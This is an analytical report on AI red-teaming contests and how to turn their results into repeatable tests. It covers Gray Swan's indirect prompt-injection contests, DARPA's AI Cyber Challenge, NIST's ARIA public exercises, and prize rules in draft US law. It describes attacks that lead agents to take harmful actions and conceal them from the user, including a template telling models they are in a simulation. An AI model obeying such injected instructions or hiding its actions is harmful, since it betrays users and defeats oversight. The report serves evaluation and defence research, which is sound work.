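Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 of them (about 3.4%) succeeded. The paper also gives an average success rate of 12.7%, apparently because it divides successes by user sessions, which could include several attempts. Hidden instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and attacks through the chat in 5.7%. Participants broke every model in every scenario at least once. Some of the successes may be false, because participants have no reason to appeal when the AI judge wrongly accepts a failed attack.

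Gray Swan then started a recurring contest about hijacking alone, which researchers also call indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week round with 464 participants, 13 models and $40,000 in prizes. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. In most scenarios, ordinary code checked the action and a model grader scored the reply. After the researchers removed duplicates, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts had succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

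According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, Gray Swan held further rounds until at least August 2026, with UK AISI and CAISSI among its partners. The US centre, CAISI, helped analyse the round that Dziemian and colleagues describe. In return, it receives data from the contest, including participants' strategies, which it plans to use to improve its own security tests.

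### Building systems that repair software

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The 48 scored challenges came from 24 software projects and contained 63 known flaws. The organisers wrote most of these flaws themselves, so that no model could have seen them in training.

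A team could earn up to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw, up to 6 for a repair that left the software working, and up to 1 for correctly judging a warning from another security program. Linking all the evidence about one flaw could earn 7 points, but a wrong link could lose the team as many. Late submissions earned less. Inaccuracy also reduced a team's score on a challenge, by 6% if half its submissions were wrong and by 13% if 60% were.

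| Team | Final score | Penalty for inaccuracy | Known or suspected problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 0.4 | Failed on every challenge from one Java project |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 0.6 | Gained little after the third of seven phases, perhaps for lack of disk space |
| Theori | 210.7 | 16.3 | Gained little after the fourth phase, perhaps for the same reason |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 13.5 | Only 23% of its repairs were correct |
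| Shellphish | 135.9 | 0.1 | Set its budget for language models incorrectly |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 0.3 | Lost most of its points for repairs through a submission bug |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.1 | Ran out of memory and stopped |

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the score differences to how stable the systems were. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which team had the best method for finding flaws. It also depended on the scoring rules, since Theori would have finished second without the penalties.

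Another laboratory could measure the systems' skill separately from the effect of crashes by repairing the systems and rerunning the final. Finalists had to publish their code, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the winning team, and the organisers are releasing the challenges. Rerunning all seven systems at their original budgets would cost up to $945,000. But some of the language models they used may no longer be available, and newer models may have been trained on the published flaws.

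The contest also shows the value of trying out the rules. In the semifinal, a team got credit for a repair only if it had also produced an input that triggered the flaw. This disadvantaged teams that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them, so in the final the organisers tested each repair against the inputs of all teams. They also held three unscored rounds before the final.

DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge may have had a worse problem. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) cites a competitor's claim that, in a simulation, an entry that did nothing would have finished third. Organisers can easily check for this by scoring a few trivial entries before they publish the rules.

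### Letting the public test AI

Only software takes part in NIST's tests on hidden data, but the pilot of its ARIA programme, in autumn 2024, also used human attackers. NIST worked with the non-profit Humane Intelligence, which ran an online "capture-the-flag" exercise where participants tried to reach set goals in given scenarios. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), an account by the organisers, calls the exercise the first AI red-teaming event open to all residents of a country. NIST published its report on the pilot in 2025, as cited in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026).

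The online phase ran until 9 October, according to a participant's blog post, *Red Teaming*. The participant writes in *Red Teaming 2* that more than 500 people took part and that the 30 highest scorers went on to an event at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. There they worked together to attack four language models, whose uses included ordinary chat, answering questions from stored documents, and generating video avatars. In their account, the organisers do not name the US government partner in this second exercise.

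Human attackers make scores harder to compare. If they choose their own targets, a model that attracts the best attackers will look weaker than it is, so a campaign should assign people to models at random. The event at CAMLIS could show what skilled attackers can do, but it was a poor test of what happens with ordinary users. Because the 30 people worked together, their results are closer to those of one team than to 30 independent measurements.

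The organisers propose such exercises as a general model for public red-teaming. Their third example is a challenge in Singapore on cultural bias that covered nine countries and languages. Bias is a good subject for a public event because people who know a language and culture may notice insults or stereotypes that a security specialist would miss. Such an event could also draw attention to harms that testbeds neglect when they put security first.

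A program can check whether an agent sent a forbidden email much more easily than whether an answer is biased. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that people often disagree about what counts as harm. At GRT 2, a public red-teaming contest, judges worked all weekend to assess every report by hand. Testbed staff can use the findings of such an event to decide what to test, but they will usually have to write the automated test themselves.

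### From a successful attack to a repeatable test

Gray Swan's contests show how to turn attacks into a test that another laboratory can run. Testers start by collecting the successful attacks and their logs. For each attack, they need the exact text, the scenario, the model version, the agent's actions and the judge's decision.

They then remove duplicates. Dziemian and colleagues removed an attack only if it was identical to an earlier one on the same model and scenario. This left near-copies, including a group of 63 successful attacks that used almost the same template, which told the model it was in a simulation. The template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. If such a group makes up a large part of a test, a developer can improve its score by blocking a single template. Testers can reduce this problem by limiting how many attacks they include from each group.

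Both contests limited how many attacks each combination of model and scenario could contribute. The 2025 contest took up to five, after a stricter AI judge had filtered them, for a total of 4,700 attacks. The later contest took up to nine, for a total of 2,679.

The next step is to rerun each successful attack, because some succeeded by luck. Suppose participants try 1,000 weak attacks that work 2% of the time and 20 strong ones that work 80% of the time. About 20 weak and 16 strong attacks will succeed. If the testers rerun these 36 once, about 13 will succeed again, nearly all of them strong. If they rerun each one five times and keep those that succeed at least three times, they will keep about 15 strong attacks and almost certainly no weak ones. They should still record the weak attacks, which matter if an attacker can try many times.

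Dziemian and colleagues included attacks without requiring a successful rerun. When they later ran the whole set once on each model, many attacks failed on the model where they had first succeeded. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks that had originally worked succeeded again. The researchers acknowledge that a single run can be unreliable and would prefer several.

A testbed should keep some attacks hidden from developers, because they may tune their models to the ones they have seen. Gray Swan gives developers the attacks on their own models. A testbed that does the same should first split the attacks into a shared set and a hidden set, keeping all variants of a template in the same set.

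The testers can then run the set on models that were not in the contest. The table shows how often the 2,679 attacks succeeded on some of the 15 models that Dziemian and colleagues tested.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | In the contest? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% | Yes |
| Nova 1 Premier | 51% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | Yes |

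Part of the gap between the two Gemini models is due to how the researchers chose the attacks. The set includes attacks that had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro but none that participants had developed against Gemini 3 Pro. However, at most 369 attacks, nine per scenario, came from those that had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of these had succeeded again, Gemini 2.5 Pro would still have failed against 36% of the rest. Gemini 3 Pro therefore seems to resist this set better.

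How well an attack transfers to other models depends on which model it first beat. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, whereas none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Since only 1.6% of the attacks in the set were ones that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the overall score mainly measures how well a model resists attacks that beat weaker models. Testers should also report results separately for attacks that beat robust models, because those attacks are probably closer to what a skilled attacker would use.

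Attacks from the 2025 contest also worked when reused. With one attack per scenario, the 19 models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten attacks, most broke them in nearly all. These results include two models that had not been in the contest. Because most models are so close to the maximum with ten attacks, the ten-attack score is almost useless for ranking them, and the single-attack score is better.

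Finally, testers replace attacks that no longer work on any current model. They should archive the old ones, because a later model could be vulnerable to them. As with retired test questions, they should also run a few models on both the old and new sets before comparing scores. Dziemian and colleagues plan quarterly updates with new scenarios and models.

### Limits of contests, and how to reduce them

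Nobody can repeat a public competition exactly, because participants learn from one contest to the next and different people take part. About 3% of attempts succeeded in each of Gray Swan's two contests, but this does not show that agents stayed equally secure, because the scenarios, the models and the definition of success had all changed.

Organisers could check whether attackers had improved by including the same open model, stored on their own computers, in every round and repeating some of the scenarios. If the attackers' success rate on those scenarios rose from 4% to 8% against this model but stayed at 4% against a developer's latest one, the attackers had probably improved and the developer had kept up with them. This check would be less reliable if participants had learned the fixed model's particular weaknesses.

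Prizes also affect what participants try. Paying for the number of successes, as the 2025 contest partly did, encourages people to reuse one attack wherever it works. In the later contest, four of the five main groups of near-identical attacks each came from a single person. Organisers could pay more for attacks that differ from earlier ones. To keep participants from choosing models by reputation, Gray Swan showed each person a different set of false names for the models. Most models attracted 130 to 160 people, but the number of attempts per model still varied. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, received about 12,000 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 19,600.

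Because a few people can contribute so many attacks, the usual error ranges are too narrow. Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% for agents that use tools, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is so narrow that they appear to have treated all attempts as independent. Resampling whole participants instead of single attempts would give a more realistic range, if the logs record who made each attempt.

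If nobody finds an attack, that may be only weak evidence that the system is secure. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios. If they had spread their attempts evenly, each scenario would have received about 324. Even if 324 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could be as high as 0.9%. At that rate, an agent that read 1,000 malicious emails would obey about nine of them. In practice, participants may have abandoned the hardest scenarios after far fewer attempts. Complete logs would at least show how hard they tried, including attempts they never submitted for judging.

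Contests can exaggerate the danger as well. In the later one, attackers saw the conversation and knew which action the agent had to take, and Gray Swan asked developers to switch off additional filters. But participants had only one chance to insert their instructions, whereas a real attacker might adapt to the agent's response. Reflection's report describes a newer three-week contest against agents running their production software, which should be more realistic. The software may change during the contest, so the organisers would need to record its version for every attempt.

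Publishing successful attacks lets other researchers check them, but it also helps criminals. Gray Swan released the scenarios and test software but withheld most of the attacks. The 95 it published had all worked on an open Qwen model and on none of the closed models. It offers to run the full set for others on request. UK AISI and CAISI received all the data, so either institute could repeat the analysis without making the attacks public. Gray Swan could release more attacks once developers have had time to respond. A delay protects users less if the attack works on an open model, because people may keep using old copies.

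### Prizes in proposed US law

Participants in the hackathon required by section 401 would look for weaknesses in AI systems. Section 422 of the same U.S. House of Representatives draft would create a programme of prize competitions, mainly to reward people for building things. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would have a year from enactment to set up the programme, and the heads of agencies such as NIST and DARPA would help choose the challenges. Possible subjects include AI safety, interpretability and preventing misuse, but also new materials, shipping and border security.

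For each competition, the office would have to publish a specific problem statement, the prizes, and the "targets, success metrics, validation protocols" it would use to judge entries. The draft sets no minimum prize, and the programme would end five years after enactment. Congress's chief auditor, the Comptroller General, would have to examine whether the prizes led to technology that would not otherwise exist and whether a grant or contract would have done as well.

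The AI Grand Challenges Act, a separate bipartisan bill, would put the National Science Foundation in charge of prize competitions. According to the Office of Senator Cory Booker's *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), each competition would have a prize of at least $1 million, and one on cancer at least $10 million. The foundation would also have to develop success metrics and validation protocols. It could accept money from companies but could not consider those contributions when choosing winners.

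A prize of $1 million is nearly six times the total prize fund of Gray Swan's 2025 contest. It could attract teams that need expensive computing, but it would also give them a stronger reason to exploit any weakness in the metrics. Publishing the metrics in advance makes a contest fairer and lets outsiders find such weaknesses, as long as the organisers can still correct the rules.

Section 422 does not define a validation protocol, so an agency could comply by describing how its own judges would score each entry once, even though one run of a complex system may mostly measure whether it crashes. A better protocol would have a second laboratory rerun the leading entries on hidden tasks before the agency paid the prize. At the budgets of the AI Cyber Challenge, this would cost up to $135,000 per entry, which seems reasonable for a prize of $1 million or more.
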